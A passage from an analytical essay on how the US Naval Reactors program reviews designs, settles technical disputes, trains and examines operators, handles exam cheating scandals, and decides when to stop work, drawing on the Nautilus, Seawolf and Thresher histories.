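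The program tries to separate these pressures by making decisions in a set order. Bowman said that his staff first worked out the range of technically acceptable answers and only then looked for one that fitted the cost and schedule. If they needed more time or money, they asked for it. They would thus rule out a seal that might slow the valve to 12 seconds before anybody discussed what it saved. The rule is sensible, but the same people decide what is technically acceptable and what fits the cost and schedule. An engineer who knows that the ship sails in May might find it easier to believe that 10 seconds was a cautious limit.

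According to NASA, the program argues that keeping project management inside Naval Reactors protects safety from this sort of pressure. An outside project manager could push for the quicker seal and leave the engineers to worry about the reactor, but one inside the program is responsible for both the schedule and the reactor. The argument holds as long as the project manager's concern for the reactor changes how he treats the schedule, and the schedule doesn't weaken that concern.

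The program's own reviewers have very little independence from it. NASA's team devised a scale of reviewers' independence, from Type 0, a project manager's own checkers, to Type 5, an outside body with its own funding. The team rated laboratory managers who were not leading a design as Type 1. It rated the director of reactor safety and the laboratory safety organizations as Type 2, because they reported to senior people within the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design reviews were Type 4, and the congressional auditors were Type 5. Type 3 was for reviewers who report to someone above the program but within the wider organization, and none of NASA's Type 3 examples came from Naval Reactors. Such a reviewer might report on reactor safety to the Secretary of the Navy instead of to the director of Naval Reactors.

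| Reviewer | Independent of the author? | Of schedule and budget? | Of the program? | What happens if the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurring engineer | Yes | Partly | No | The director settles the dispute if nobody else can |
| Reactor Safety and Analysis | Yes | Mostly | No | The same |
| Second laboratory | Yes | Mostly | No | Headquarters considers the objection |
| Laboratory safety committee | Yes | Mostly | No | The general manager settles the dispute if necessary |
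| Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Naval Reactors considers the advice |

The program lacks outside reviewers because it has mostly favored expertise over independence. More independent reviewers tend to know less about the particular system, a problem NASA's team called the "Independence Dilemma." The best person to judge the new seal is probably somebody who has spent 20 years on similar valves, and that person almost certainly works for Naval Reactors or one of its contractors.

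### When nobody objects

Every reviewer might sign the valve letter at the first attempt because the seal is excellent. They might also sign because they were busy, trusted the author, or each assumed that someone else had checked the closing time, and the signatures would look the same.

Naval Reactors therefore makes managers responsible for having a proposal critically examined even when nobody has objected to it. A section head who sees only agreement should ask someone to argue against the seal, or ask how the laboratory knows that heating simulates ten years of use. Bowman listed the questions the program tries to ask on every issue, including "How do you know?", "What is the worst that could happen?" and "What are the dissenting opinions?" The last question presupposes that there are some, and Bowman said he felt uncomfortable when he heard no differing views on an important decision.

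Rickover wanted managers to train their staff to argue forcefully for opposing views as well as their own. The program teaches the danger of unheard minority opinions through a seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Under the rule, a manager at Naval Reactors is supposed to look for other people's doubts. In most organizations, someone has to notice a problem, decide to speak, and then persuade people who would rather move on. The Naval Reactors approach seems right, because a manager can ask an awkward question at less risk than a junior engineer can.

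Managers can assign an engineer to argue against a proposal, but it is much harder to make sure that they do this well. An engineer ordered to argue against a proposed seal may raise one point that already has a good answer and stop there, while one who believes the seal will wear out will keep asking for a test. A manager who likes the proposal can also choose a gentle critic. If the director is known to expect dissent, his staff may learn to bring him a small disagreement with every large decision. Program officials said in 2003 that the minority opinions they dealt with were mostly very minor differences. The engineers may have already settled the serious disputes, or some of the dissent may have been for show.

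### Pressure to agree

A concurrence process can produce conformity even though it is meant to expose disagreement. A reviewer who refuses to sign because of a single seal faces an argument with a colleague, then a meeting of section heads, and finally a written dissent before a four-star admiral. He may also need the same colleague's signature on his own letter the next month.

Most disagreements at headquarters also end before anybody writes a dissent. Often the author has improved the letter, but sometimes the reviewer has just given in, and a later reader would struggle to tell which. The laboratories' rule is better in this respect because a recommendation must include objections that the laboratory considered and rejected.

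The reviewers' similar backgrounds are probably a bigger problem. According to Bowman, nearly all the headquarters staff came straight from college, and the section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the program. They knew the plants extremely well, but they had learned about them from many of the same people.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of one another. The chance that all five miss it is one in 32, or about 3 percent. Now suppose that one flaw in ten depends on an assumption that the whole program shares, such as a belief that heating a seal is a fair test of aging, so that no reviewer would ever notice it. The chance of missing a flaw rises to almost 13 percent:

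0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.128

With ten reviewers instead of five, it is still just over 10 percent. Adding reviewers helps catch ordinary oversights but does almost nothing to catch a mistake that everybody would make.

The program encourages reviewers to dissent in several ways. Headquarters staff wear civilian clothes so that a junior officer can argue with a captain who knows less about materials. NASA found that the program expected any member of the engineering team to dissent from an action that seemed wrong, so keeping quiet is a failure to do the job. An engineer who concurs also shares responsibility for the result, possibly for the rest of a career. These practices give reviewers good reasons to report flaws they have seen, but they help less with flaws that none of the reviewers can see. The second laboratory helps a little with those, and an outsider could help more.

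Bowman told Congress that there was "never any fear of reprisal" for disagreeing, and that he gave the minority opinion the same weight as the consensus. But Bowman was the director, so he was describing how people felt about disagreeing with him. Neither he nor NASA reported how many written dissents reached him or how often the dissenter won. If he had sided with the minority in, say, one dispute out of five, that would be better evidence than his assurance that he was willing to.

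### One person settles every dispute

SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, an account of the hearing at which Bowman testified, describes him as both the program's director and its chief safety officer. The official who has to deliver working reactors therefore also decides whether a safety objection justifies delaying them.

NASA compared where technical disputes could be taken in different programs. In the shuttle program, an engineer could raise an objection through the head of a space center, the managers of human spaceflight, or the agency's safety office. For submarine equipment other than the reactor plant, the project manager had to reach agreement with a representative of the Navy's chief engineer, and disputes could go to more senior officials outside the project. For reactor disputes, NASA listed only the director. If he wrongly accepts the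 heating test, the safety reviewer who objected has no regular route of appeal.

One reply is that somebody has to decide, and that Rickover's idea of responsibility works only if it is clear who. NASA's team considered a board on which the project manager, an independent engineer and an independent safety official would each have a veto. They warned that every extra veto would reduce the project manager's authority and therefore his accountability. If all three had to approve the valve and it later jammed, each could blame the other two.

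The director is also a better judge than most senior officials would be. The law requires him to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, his long term gives him some protection from pressure, and the pink copies and letters mean he doesn't depend on one subordinate's version of events. Extra routes of appeal also don't guarantee safety, since the shuttle program had several when it lost Columbia.

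These are good reasons for having one person make the decision, but weaker reasons for having nobody check it afterwards. An outside panel could read the program's written dissents once a year and tell the Secretary of the Navy which ones it thought the director had got wrong. This wouldn't delay work on any component or take responsibility away from anybody, and it might reveal a pattern that the director couldn't see in his own decisions.

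Naval Reactors also uses a veto in at least one setting. When a shipyard tests a new reactor plant, a Joint Test Group approves the test documents and results. Its members come from the shipyard, the ship's crew, the design laboratory and the local field office, and their decisions must be unanimous. The program evidently considers a shared veto compatible with clear responsibility in a small group with a well-defined job. This may be harder to achieve in a design dispute, where doing nothing also has risks, such as leaving sailors to keep tightening the old seal if the new one isn't approved.

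### The limits of outside advice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's outside design review happens early in a ship's life. NASA described these reviews only in connection with new designs, and Bowman noted that a class of ships may be in service for more than 50 years. The Commission would apparently not review a replacement seal in year 20, or the hundreds of other small changes that gradually make a plant different from the one it reviewed.

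The Commission also doesn't issue a license that it could withhold. If its staff thought that 10 seconds was too long for the valve, the director could listen to them and still disagree. NASA didn't report whether this had ever happened or what would follow if it did.

Advice can still have some force, because a director who rejected a written warning from the country's civilian nuclear regulator would have a hard time explaining himself to Congress after an accident. The program may also find it easier to discuss its doubts with an adviser than with a regulator who could stop the ship from sailing. But the reports are classified, which makes a warning easier to ignore because the public can't see what the reviewers said or whether the program acted on it.

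The best outside evidence on the internal checks comes from congressional auditors. They spent 14 months on the program in the early 1990s, with free access to its staff, sites and records, and told Congress that they had found no significant deficiencies. They saw the large number of audits as a sign of thoroughness, since nearly all the faults the audits found were minor. Their verdict carries considerable weight because they had no stake in the program. But they reviewed environmental, health and safety practices at the laboratories and land-based reactors, not whether headquarters had decided its technical disputes correctly. Judging that would have required reading the dissents and working out who had been right.

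## Selection, training and examination

Every check described so far relies on people who understand reactors. In the valve example, the project officer knew the closing time mattered to the safety analysis, so he noticed that a reviewer was missing. Someone without that knowledge could have confirmed that the letter had the right signatures, but would have had to take the author's word about the seal.

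Operators need the same kind of understanding. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let water escape from the primary system. One gauge seemed to show the system filling up, so the operators, whose training had warned them against overfilling it, cut back the emergency cooling water. They didn't know that this rule stopped applying when the pressure was also falling, which was a sign that water was boiling inside the system and pushing up the gauge reading.

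According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, Rickover wanted naval operators to know why they took each action as well as what to do. That takes a long time to teach, and the program first tries to choose people who can learn it.

### Getting in

The Navy recruits enlisted operators from high school graduates who do well on aptitude and entrance exams. Officers usually have a degree in engineering, physical science or mathematics, and must also pass interviews. In 2003, NASA found that at least two senior headquarters engineers interviewed each officer candidate. The director then interviewed every candidate himself and made the final decision. Candidates for engineering jobs at headquarters saw three senior staff before they saw him.

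Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* reports that Rickover interviewed every officer accepted for nuclear training until he retired. In one interview Yang describes, a candidate said he liked hiking. Rickover promised to hire him if he brought proof by the next morning that he had climbed nearby Goat Mountain, which turned out to be a structure for mountain goats at a zoo. The candidate jumped into the enclosure, climbed to the top while a tourist took his picture, and got the job.

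The zoo test may have shown initiative, but it couldn't show whether the candidate would notice a bad weld. A technical interview comes closer, because an engineer can ask why a formula holds, or change one condition in a problem and see whether the candidate realizes what else must change.

The director's interview makes him personally responsible for the quality of the officers, since he can't blame a personnel department for choosing them. According to Bowman, the director also has a say in their later assignments. The U.S. Navy's *PA 100B* (2025), which contains the entry rules for the program's engineers and instructors, still leaves admission decisions to the director. The drawback is that one person's taste affects a whole profession for eight years. If a director favors candidates who think as he does, he will later hear fewer of the differing opinions he says he wants.

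### School and prototype

The table shows the usual routes into the program. The times for operators come from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program and a briefing by Joint Base Charleston, the South Carolina base where most of the training takes place. The headquarters times come from a U.S. Navy recruiting flyer (2025).

| | Enlisted operator | Officer on a ship | Headquarters engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
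| First course | Nuclear Field "A" School, 12 to 18 weeks | – | Officer Development School, 5 weeks |
| Theory | Nuclear Power School, 24 weeks | Nuclear Power School, 24 weeks | Bettis Reactor Engineering School, 6 months |
| Practice on a working reactor | 24 weeks | 24 weeks | – |
| First assignment | Ship | Ship | Headquarters, 4 years |

The "A" School teaches enlisted sailors mathematics and the basics of their trade, such as electrical or mechanical work. At Nuclear Power School, they then study thermodynamics, reactor principles and radiation at first-year college level. Officers study the same subjects at graduate level, along with others such as electrical engineering and reactor dynamics.

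A new class starts at Nuclear Power School every eight weeks, and three classes of about 400 students each usually run at once. The training command produces about 2,600 graduates a year. Joint Base Charleston gives no failure rate, so it is hard to judge how far the schools remove weak students and how far they bring them up to standard. The "A" School has a dedicated adviser for every 25 students, so the Navy evidently makes some effort to keep them.

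Students then go to a prototype, where they run a real reactor under supervision. Charleston uses two old attack submarines, La Jolla and San Francisco, which the Navy converted into moored training ships by removing their tactical systems and adding safety features. The other prototype, in New York, resumed training students after a break of seven and a half years, during which workers refueled and overhauled the reactor. *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command* (Rabbipal, 2026) describes the return.

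At the prototype, students learn to operate the plant under normal conditions and during casualties, the Navy's word for equipment failures and other emergencies. Each student must qualify at a watch station on an operating reactor before joining a ship. The full training program takes about 12 months for officers and 20 for enlisted sailors.

The Navy plans to spend $338 million on full-scale simulators in Charleston, with the first trainees arriving in the mid-2030s. A simulator lets instructors stage accidents that nobody would risk on a real reactor. But it can reproduce only the behavior its designers programmed, and real plants sometimes behave in ways the designers did not expect. If the simulators eventually replace much of the time on working reactors, students may see less of this unexpected behavior before they go to sea.

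### Schooling for headquarters engineers

When Rickover set up his headquarters, nobody offered a course in designing naval reactors. He required each officer and engineer he hired to submit a self-study plan in physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Yang puts the total study time at 854 hours, or about a year at 16 hours a week. Rickover also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a master's degree in nuclear engineering, and with Oak Ridge on a one-year reactor course that began in 1950.

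Recruits now attend the Bettis Reactor Engineering School in Washington. NASA explained that the school's purpose was to give everyone an equivalent understanding of nuclear engineering as the program applies it. Concurrence depends on this shared knowledge, because a materials specialist cannot judge a whole valve proposal without knowing something about fluid flow and reactor physics.

A shared education also helps create shared assumptions, which can keep every reviewer from seeing some mistakes. At Oak Ridge, Rickover's engineers studied beside people from utilities and private shipyards, whereas the Bettis school teaches nuclear engineering as the program practices it. Recruits arrive with degrees from many universities, and headquarters briefs its staff on problems elsewhere, such as corrosion in commercial reactors. Still, the program could probably learn something by sending a few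 engineers to work at a civilian plant for a year.

### Examination at sea

A sailor who qualified at a prototype must qualify again on the ship. The crew treats the earlier qualification as a claim to test, much as headquarters treats a laboratory's recommendation. To advance, an officer must also pass a headquarters examination to qualify as an engineer officer. Before taking command of a nuclear-powered ship, an officer must complete a course at headquarters.

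Even experienced operators continue to take tests. In 2003, most ships gave all their nuclear operators a written exam at least once a month. Operators also had to requalify every two years with another written exam and sometimes an oral board. The captain, the executive officer (the second-in-command) and the engineer officer were exempt from requalification, but they supervised training and taught many of the sessions.

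Crews also practice for equipment failures and other emergencies. In a drill, an instructor might announce that a pump has failed and watch how the operators respond. The drills test whether people can use what they know under pressure and whether they notice one another's mistakes.

The ship itself runs all these tests, and a captain might set easy exams or overlook a weak performance. The Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination is the outside check. NASA reported that a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board of four to seven people conducted it every year, usually over two or three days. One or two of the board's members were senior officers who had commanded ships.

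The examiners oversaw written tests for the entire engineering department, read all of its records, interviewed selected sailors and watched casualty drills. They looked especially closely at everyday operations and whether the crew followed written procedures. Before leaving, they told the captain what they had found, emphasizing weaknesses.

Using several methods makes the examination harder to pass by memorization alone. A sailor who has memorized the steps for a failed pump can write them down correctly, but an interviewer can ask why the second step must come before the third, and a drill will show whether he can carry out the steps while an alarm is sounding.

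The board reported to the ship's command authority and separately to Naval Reactors headquarters, so a commander who needed the ship at sea couldn't easily keep a poor result from the director. But the director also set the standards for the examination, so the examiners would probably miss anything important that the standards omitted. Crews also know roughly when an examination is due and can prepare for it, as the crew of the Hampton was doing when its false logs were discovered.

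Before a new ship's reactor starts up for the first time, a headquarters team examines the crew's knowledge, and the director must personally approve the startup. This check is stronger than an examination of a ship already in service, because the reactor isn't yet running and failing the crew doesn't interrupt a deployment.

### The Challenger seminar

The program teaches that people who understand how a plant works may still not speak up about it, or may not be listened to when they do. It teaches this partly through a three-hour seminar, "The Challenger Accident Re-examined", which the Knolls laboratory began giving in 1996. By May 2003 the laboratory had given the seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people.

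The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold weather had stiffened them. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

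The seminar begins with the technical failure and the events that led to it, then moves to a structured discussion. It draws partly on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, in which she argued that NASA and the company had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. The engineers who objected were thus challenging a judgment their colleagues had made many times.

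The seminar reinforces the program's rule that managers must seek out minority opinions. People with doubts may have only a suspicion and incomplete data. The engineers in the Challenger case felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. A manager who has learned this might respond to an engineer's vague worry about a seal by helping her find out whether she is right.

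The program took the lesson seriously enough to repeat it for years, but the numbers don't measure whether managers who attended became any better at finding dissent. Three months after the loss of Columbia, fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session, where the Navy taught them about an earlier accident at their own agency.

### Cheating on the Memphis

Cheating makes exam results unreliable evidence of what sailors know. In November 2010 the Navy discovered a cheating ring on the attack submarine Memphis. According to The Christian Science Monitor, sailors received answers by email before qualification exams, took tests unsupervised and openly asked officers for answer keys.

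The Navy relieved the captain, Commander Charles Maher, on 18 November, while it was investigating ten members of the crew (Military Periscope (2010)). The submarine eventually lost about a tenth of its crew to disciplinary measures. The sailor who complained that the punishments were too harsh compared them to losing one's license for life for driving 5 miles an hour over the speed limit.

He argued that many other sailors cheated and got away with it. Christopher Brownfield, a former submarine officer, made a similar claim about the USS Hartford in a 2010 book, writing that his superiors had urged him to use an answer key to pass a nuclear exam. In an interview quoted in Old Salt Blog's *Cheating Scandal on Submarine USS Memphis*, he called cheating on the ship "almost universal".

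Brownfield and other former officers blamed the exams for the cheating. They said that captains competed to show how proficient their crews were, and made the tests so hard and so remote from the job that sailors who could handle the reactor perfectly well couldn't pass honestly.

Brownfield said that the Navy investigators who dismissed the wider claims had never contacted him, which makes their finding less convincing. But his own evidence was also limited, since he knew only one ship well and had a book to sell. Kirkland Donald, then the program's director, took a position between the two. In September 2010, two months before the Memphis ring came to light, he wrote to the Chief of Naval Operations that he wished he could say the problem was solved, but that "occasional events" showed otherwise.

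### Cheating at Charleston

A larger cheating case emerged in February 2014 on one of the moored training ships at Charleston. Senior enlisted instructors, who had already served at sea and were now training new operators, cheated on the written exam they had to pass to qualify as engineering watch supervisors.

Someone copied the master file of exams and answers from a Navy computer, probably between 2004 and 2006. The file, which sailors called the "Pencil Files", contained all 600 answers to five versions of the exam. Sailors shared it by personal email, disk and thumb drive. They also told one another which version was coming up, so each sailor needed to learn only about 120 answers.

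Burns (2014) reported in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that the cheating ring operated for at least seven years. It ended when a sailor told his superiors about it on 2 February 2014. He had read about Air Force officers cheating on exams at a nuclear missile base, and had become more worried about being caught than about going against his colleagues.

*Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) reports that the Navy first suspected about 30 people of cheating. Investigators conducted more than 950 interviews and implicated 78 enlisted sailors. John Richardson, the director, removed 34 from the program and began discharging them from the Navy. He suspended the punishment of two others and exonerated 32. The remaining ten, suspected of running the cheating ring, faced a criminal investigation. One officer received a verbal warning for weak oversight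 of the exams.

Richardson said there was "never any question" that the sailors had operated the reactors safely. He may have been right, because the instructors had fleet experience and others could watch them work. But the Navy required the exam because it wanted more evidence, and for at least seven years a pass was poor evidence that an instructor on the ship knew the material.

The long delay in discovering the cheating ring is a bigger problem for the program than the cheating itself. Field office staff worked at training sites, and headquarters should have completed at least three of its two-yearly audits while the ring was active. The exam questions had barely changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes, and the five versions came up in a predictable order. An auditor with no knowledge of reactors could have discovered this by comparing old exam papers, so the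 program needs administrative checks as well as technical expertise.

### What frequent tests can and can't do

The Memphis and Charleston cases don't show that the program should stop testing people. Someone who hasn't dealt with a rare emergency for two years will forget some of the details, and a test can reveal this before the emergency happens. Practicing recall also helps people remember information.

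Frequent tests are difficult to keep secure. If a ship's engineering department sets a 30-question exam every month, it needs 360 questions a year. Busy officers will be tempted to reuse old questions, and sailors to save the answers. The temptation is greater if a poor score can damage a sailor's career or make the captain look bad.

When Richardson met each of the accused at Charleston, they commonly told him that they had seen little risk of getting caught and that their work had put them under stress. Better security addresses only the first of these explanations. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the Navy also needed "measures to discourage the motivation to cheat". The program tightened control of the exams, and Richardson said he was taking steps to ease the pressure on instructors and improve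 ethics training.

The Navy could sensibly separate the tests by purpose. A monthly test could help sailors and their instructors find gaps in the sailors' knowledge, with no penalty for a low score. The Navy could then concentrate its security on the less frequent exams that decide whether someone may operate a reactor, and rely more on interviews and drills, where an answer key is less useful. Captains would have to avoid using the monthly scores to compare people, or the old incentives would return.

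Severe punishment gives sailors a strong reason not to cheat, but it can also discourage them from reporting friends who do. In Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014), Richardson said that the program usually removed anyone caught cheating and that the Navy generally discharged them. A sailor who discovers that his friends are cheating therefore knows that reporting them will probably end their careers. The investigators established that 32 people on the Charleston training ship knew about the scheme, and it still lasted for years.

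### The strain on sailors

Trainees have a heavy workload even when everybody follows the rules. Joint Base Charleston says that sailors work about 1,500 hours during their six months at the prototype, including rotating shifts. That is about 58 hours a week. Rotating shifts make it harder to sleep, and tired people are worse at noticing the small irregularities that the program wants them to catch.

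The workload doesn't necessarily fall when students graduate. New arrivals on a ship have to requalify while also working, and qualified operators have to fit training, drills and exams around their watches and maintenance. A submarine has little room for extra people, so crew members have to prepare for exams in time taken from their other work or their rest.

Instructors ashore can face similar pressure. Burns put the number of instructors at Charleston at about 300, although earlier reports said 150. Even if there were 300, the 34 sailors Richardson expelled made up more than a tenth of them. Unless the Navy replaced those sailors quickly, the remaining instructors would have had to take on more work at a site where stress had already contributed to the cheating.

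The Navy has put mental health staff inside the Charleston training command, which also has a wellness center. These services can help struggling students, especially if they can use them without fearing for their place in the program, but they don't shorten the working week. The Navy also offers entry bonuses and special pay, which compensate people for a demanding job and may persuade more of them to stay, but don't offset the effects of lost sleep on people standing watch.

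## Stopping work and keeping safety margins

A well-trained operator who notices something wrong also needs the authority to stop work. People at Naval Reactors have stopped single operations, which sets work back by minutes or hours. They have also delayed ships by weeks or months and abandoned a type of reactor, which can waste years of work.

### Stopping an operation

Suppose a procedure requires a shipyard mechanic to check that a pressure gauge reads zero before he opens a valve, and the gauge reads slightly above zero. Even if he suspects that the needle is sticking, the program's rule is that he must stop until engineers have explained the reading or written a procedure that allows for it. In Bowman's version of the rule, which NASA quoted, people must follow procedures strictly, with "work stopped and reengineered if conditions do not match the procedure".

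The specialists concurred in the procedure only for certain conditions. If the mechanic carries on in other conditions, he is doing work that nobody has reviewed, even though the procedure has all the required signatures. The rule to stop when conditions differ doesn't help when the procedure itself is wrong, because conditions can match a faulty procedure.

Field office staff also watch work in the shipyards, usually unannounced and on any of the three daily shifts. If they see a minor fault, they write a deficiency report, and the manager must reply with a correction. If they see an unsafe operation, they can stop it themselves.

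More people can stop work while a shipyard tests a new reactor plant. The shipyard's shift test engineer must stop a test if a problem could make the plant unsafe, and then ask the ship's officer on watch to put the plant in a safe condition. Anyone monitoring the plant for the Joint Test Group can also stop the test, but all four organizations in the group have to agree to change the procedure. It is sensible to make stopping easier than changing the procedure because a needless halt usually delays the test by a few hours, while a mistaken decision to continue could damage the reactor.

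Rickover used his own authority to stop work during the first sea trial of the submarine Thresher in April 1961. According to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, a government history of the program, Rickover discovered just before the trial that the shipyard planned to take the ship to a record depth with no special precautions. He argued until two in the morning for a descent in steps of 100 feet, with checks of the seawater pipes at each step. During the dive, a gauge showed far more stress on the hull than anyone expected. Rickover thought the gauge was probably wrong, but he halted the dive.

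The gauge was wrong, and Thresher completed the dive 24 days later. Halting was still a good decision because nobody could check the gauge at sea and the hull might have been failing. People who are allowed to stop only when they are sure of a danger will keep going in most cases where the danger is real.

### Delaying a ship

In September 1954, a 1.5-inch-wide steam pipe burst during dockside tests of Nautilus. The Defense Department said the pipe had no connection with the nuclear plant. TIME's *Pipe Trouble* reported that the pipe burst because the builder, Electric Boat, had mixed two kinds of pipe in its warehouses. The specifications called for seamless pipe, but some of the pipe in the ship was a weaker kind with a welded seam. The same mix-up affected Seawolf, which the yard was still building.

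A crew member named Nardone, whom the U.S. Navy interviewed for a history page, recalled that nobody could tell good pipe from bad without destroying it. The yard therefore replaced all the piping in the engine room with new seamless pipe, although replacing only the burst pipe would have been quick.

The Navy commissioned Nautilus on schedule on 30 September, but the ship could not sail. On 5 October Rear Admiral B. E. Manseau, the acting chief of the Bureau of Ships, announced a delay of at least three months, according to a newspaper report reprinted in theleansubmariner's *What's that hissing sound* (2024). Electric Boat worked hard to make up the time. It had aimed to finish the ship by 1 January 1955, and the reactor started up on 30 December.

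Most of the pipes the yard tore out would probably have held. The Navy accepted the delay because it no longer had evidence that they would hold, and because it had no rival that might get a nuclear submarine to sea first.

Rickover was less strict on the morning Nautilus first got under way. Minutes after she left the pier, the engineering officer reported a loud noise in the gears that drove one of her propellers. Normally the captain would have gone straight back to the dock, but boats full of reporters were watching, and Rickover was determined not to end the trial unless he had to. The ship continued down the river on her other propeller while engineers inspected the gears. They found a loose locking pin and replaced it within minutes.

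The decision was defensible because the ship was on the surface and close to shore, and had a second propeller. But the press boats seem to have affected the decision, even though they had no bearing on whether the gears were safe. Being watched may make it hard to turn back, even for someone willing to delay a ship for months.

### Abandoning a design

According to Defense Media Network, Seawolf had the Navy's only liquid-sodium reactor. Sodium carries heat well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so a sodium-cooled reactor can produce hotter steam than a pressurized-water reactor. But sodium reacts violently with water, and in a steam generator only metal walls keep the two apart. Sodium also becomes intensely radioactive as it passes through the core, so workers must wait days after a shutdown before approaching the pipes.

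In August 1956, leaks appeared in Seawolf's steam system while the ship was running at high power beside the dock. One was in a superheater, which heats steam further after the water has boiled. The yard bypassed the superheaters, which let the ship run at reduced power but lost much of the advantage of using sodium.

That November, Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would replace the plant with a water-cooled one like the one in Nautilus. The leaks influenced him, but he had broader objections. He thought sodium plants were expensive, complicated and slow to repair, and that small faults could put them out of action for a long time. Better welding might have stopped the leaks, but the sodium would still have been just as radioactive.

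He kept the ship in service. Seawolf joined the fleet in March 1957 and stayed submerged for 60 days in 1958. She returned to Electric Boat that December, and replacing her reactor took until September 1960. The Navy lost the use of the ship for 21 months, had to install a second reactor plant, and gave up most of the benefit of years of work on sodium at the Knolls laboratory. The Navy sank the old reactor vessel in the Atlantic in 1959.

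The decision would have been much harder if sodium had been the program's only design. Rickover had developed two, and by November 1956 Nautilus, which used the other, had been at sea for nearly two years. Having two designs let him admit that one had failed without giving up on nuclear submarines, although paying for both had looked wasteful if one was enough.

### Designing for fewer halts

If a small fault can quickly damage a reactor, the crew must shut it down at the first odd reading, often before they know what is wrong. Naval Reactors tries to design plants that give the crew time to think.

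Large margins give the crew some of the time they need to respond to a fault. If a fault heats a component by 2 degrees a minute and damage begins 60 degrees above the normal temperature, the crew has half an hour to act. With a margin of 10 degrees, they have five minutes. More time also lets a second operator notice and correct a mistake by the first. The steadying effect of the primary water also gives the crew more time.

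Redundancy means having more than one pump, valve or power supply for an essential job. In July 1961, a coolant leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 forced the crew to improvise an emergency cooling system at sea. Fourteen of the crew eventually died from radiation, according to Defense Media Network.

NASA found that the program did not accept a working backup as an excuse for delaying a repair, since the designers had counted on having both pieces of equipment. If one of two pumps breaks, people may be tempted to put off the repair because the other still works, but the ship has no spare until the broken pump is fixed.

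Too many alarms can also make it harder to decide when to stop. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began. Operators who have learned to ignore 50 alarms can't easily notice an important one. Naval Reactors limits alarms to conditions that require an operator to act. Its plants don't routinely run with uncorrected alarms, and the crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they can't clear.

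The program decides which failures a plant must survive by following what its staff called Bowman's Axiom, "Expect the worst to happen." Its engineers estimate how likely different failures are, but they rely mainly on assuming that a failure has happened and calculating whether the plant would protect the crew and the public. This guards against wrongly dismissing a failure as too unlikely to matter, but not against a failure that nobody has imagined, so different groups carry out several separate analyses.

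The program is also slow to change things that work. Designers need to show a clear benefit before they depart from an existing design, and the laboratories usually write new procedures by marking up old ones. Crews working on a familiar plant have fewer unexplained readings to stop for. But an old weakness can survive because nobody can prove that removing it is worth the trouble.

All of this makes a reactor heavier and more expensive, and can make a ship slower. It also protects only the reactor, and as NASA pointed out, a submarine can fail quickly even though its reactor is designed to fail slowly.

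### The warnings before Thresher sank

Thresher was the first of a class that could dive much deeper than earlier nuclear submarines. Naval Reactors controlled the reactor and its supporting systems, while the Bureau of Ships was responsible for most of the rest. Rickover's engineers worried that the Navy was building several ships of the class before it had tried one at sea. Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded Nautilus, also wanted the Navy to build more submarines of an older class while it learned from Thresher.

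The seawater pipes that cooled the submarine's machinery had to withstand the same pressure as its hull. Workers had joined many of these pipes by silver brazing, which means melting a silver alloy into the gap between two pipes. Well-made welds were stronger, and X-rays revealed bad welds more reliably than bad brazing.

In November 1960 a brazed joint failed on the diesel submarine Barbel near test depth, the deepest a submarine can safely operate. The captain drove the submarine upward at full speed while compressed air forced water out of its ballast tanks. It surfaced within three minutes, with about 18 tons of seawater on board. In August 1961 a pipe failed on the nuclear submarine Snook.

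Ten days after the Snook incident, Rickover ordered welded joints for all reactor-compartment pipes exposed to sea pressure. By the spring of 1962, two shipyards had replaced most of the brazed joints on Thresher that were his responsibility, but the brazed joints elsewhere on the ship stayed. That June, the Navy set off explosive charges near Thresher to test her resistance to shock, and 28 brazed joints failed. Only one was in the reactor compartment, and it had just a pinhole leak.

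The same division appeared at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which had built her. In late 1961 Rickover halted all reactor work there because many X-rays of reactor welds were too poor to show whether the welds were sound. The yard then found that X-rays of other pipes on a sister ship, Tinosa, also fell short of the standard, but judged them good enough to reveal any major defect. Rickover wrote to the chief of the Bureau of Ships that steam and seawater pipes mattered as much to the ship's safety as the nuclear systems. He could halt work only on the reactor, so he could do no more than recommend that the yard meet the standard for the other pipes.

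Thresher returned to Portsmouth for an overhaul in July 1962. The Bureau told the yard to test as many of its brazed joints as possible with ultrasound, a new method that didn't require cutting them open. By the end of November the yard had tested 145 joints and found almost 14 percent below standard. On 4 December it stopped testing the old joints, and it didn't tell the Bureau about the results or the decision. The ship was behind schedule, and more testing would have meant stripping insulation from the pipes.

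Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, later told Congress that the same failure rate among the ship's roughly 3,000 brazed joints would have meant more than 400 substandard ones (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The yard had good reason to keep the ship in dock, but it halted the inspection instead.

In March 1963 the ship's new captain, Lieutenant Commander John Harvey, cut short a dockside exercise after counting 456 deficiencies, and insisted that the yard correct 186 of them before the ship went to sea. When the exercise resumed, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak, but Harvey still sailed about a week later.

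### The reactor shutdown

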